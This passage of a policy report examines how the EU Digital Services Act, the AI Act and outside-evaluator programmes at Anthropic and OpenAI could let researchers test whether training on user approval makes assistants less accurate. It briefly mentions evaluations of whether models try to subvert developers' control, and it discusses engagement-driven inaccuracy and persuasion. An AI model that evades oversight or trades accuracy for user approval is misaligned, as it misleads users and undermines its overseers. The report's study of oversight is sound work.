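On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. Its notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing risks to elections and users' mental well-being. ChatGPT is the first chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, so researchers can't yet use the designation to get data on rival assistants.

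It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The designation rests on 159.1 million monthly EU users of its search function, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messaging. They think ChatGPT's chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission says it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable".

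Researchers can request two kinds of data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The first is publicly accessible data, which would not include private chats. The second is available only after a national regulator has vetted the researchers and their project. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) says that vetted researchers may request data such as users' engagement histories and the results of A/B tests (randomised comparisons of versions). A company's commercial interests are not automatic grounds for refusal, but they can lead to stricter conditions, such as analysing the data only in a secure environment.

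If OpenAI has already tested two versions of a model trained with different weights on user approval, a vetted team could request the return rates and a sample of conversations from each, then fact-check the conversations itself. That would come close to the trial described above. But the rules cover only existing data, so researchers can't order a new experiment or choose the weights. They must also show that their project concerns a systemic risk in the EU. False claims about elections would probably qualify more easily than inaccuracy in general.

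Researchers have begun to use vetted access to study AI products. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using it to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. But in the first year of requests for public data, the Weizenbaum Institute found inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data. Private conversations are more sensitive, so requests for them may well take longer.

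The EU's AI Act gives the Commission separate powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since August 2026. It can evaluate a model directly and demand documents from its developer, so it could ask how the developer weighted user approval in training. But evaluating a model does not show whether people keep using it, and the Act has no equivalent of the DSA's data access for vetted researchers.

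### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' sources said that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies disputed parts of that account.

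Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. But METR cannot access customer data, so it apparently cannot fact-check what Claude told real users.

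OpenAI's programme, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Its four partners are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the assessors' access falls far short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. For instance, assessors cannot read the company's internal messages.

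None of the published plans compares engagement rewards in a live product. Persuasion may also fall outside reviews of OpenAI's framework for severe risks, because *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved it to other policies. More access to models before release would not make up for the missing comparison. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested.

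The publication terms could still serve as a model for an engagement trial. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Under similar terms, a company could keep its user numbers and training methods secret while the researchers published the differences in accuracy and retention. To run such a trial at Anthropic, METR would need either a sample of conversations stripped of identifying details or the right to supervise Anthropic employees as they fact-checked the conversations.
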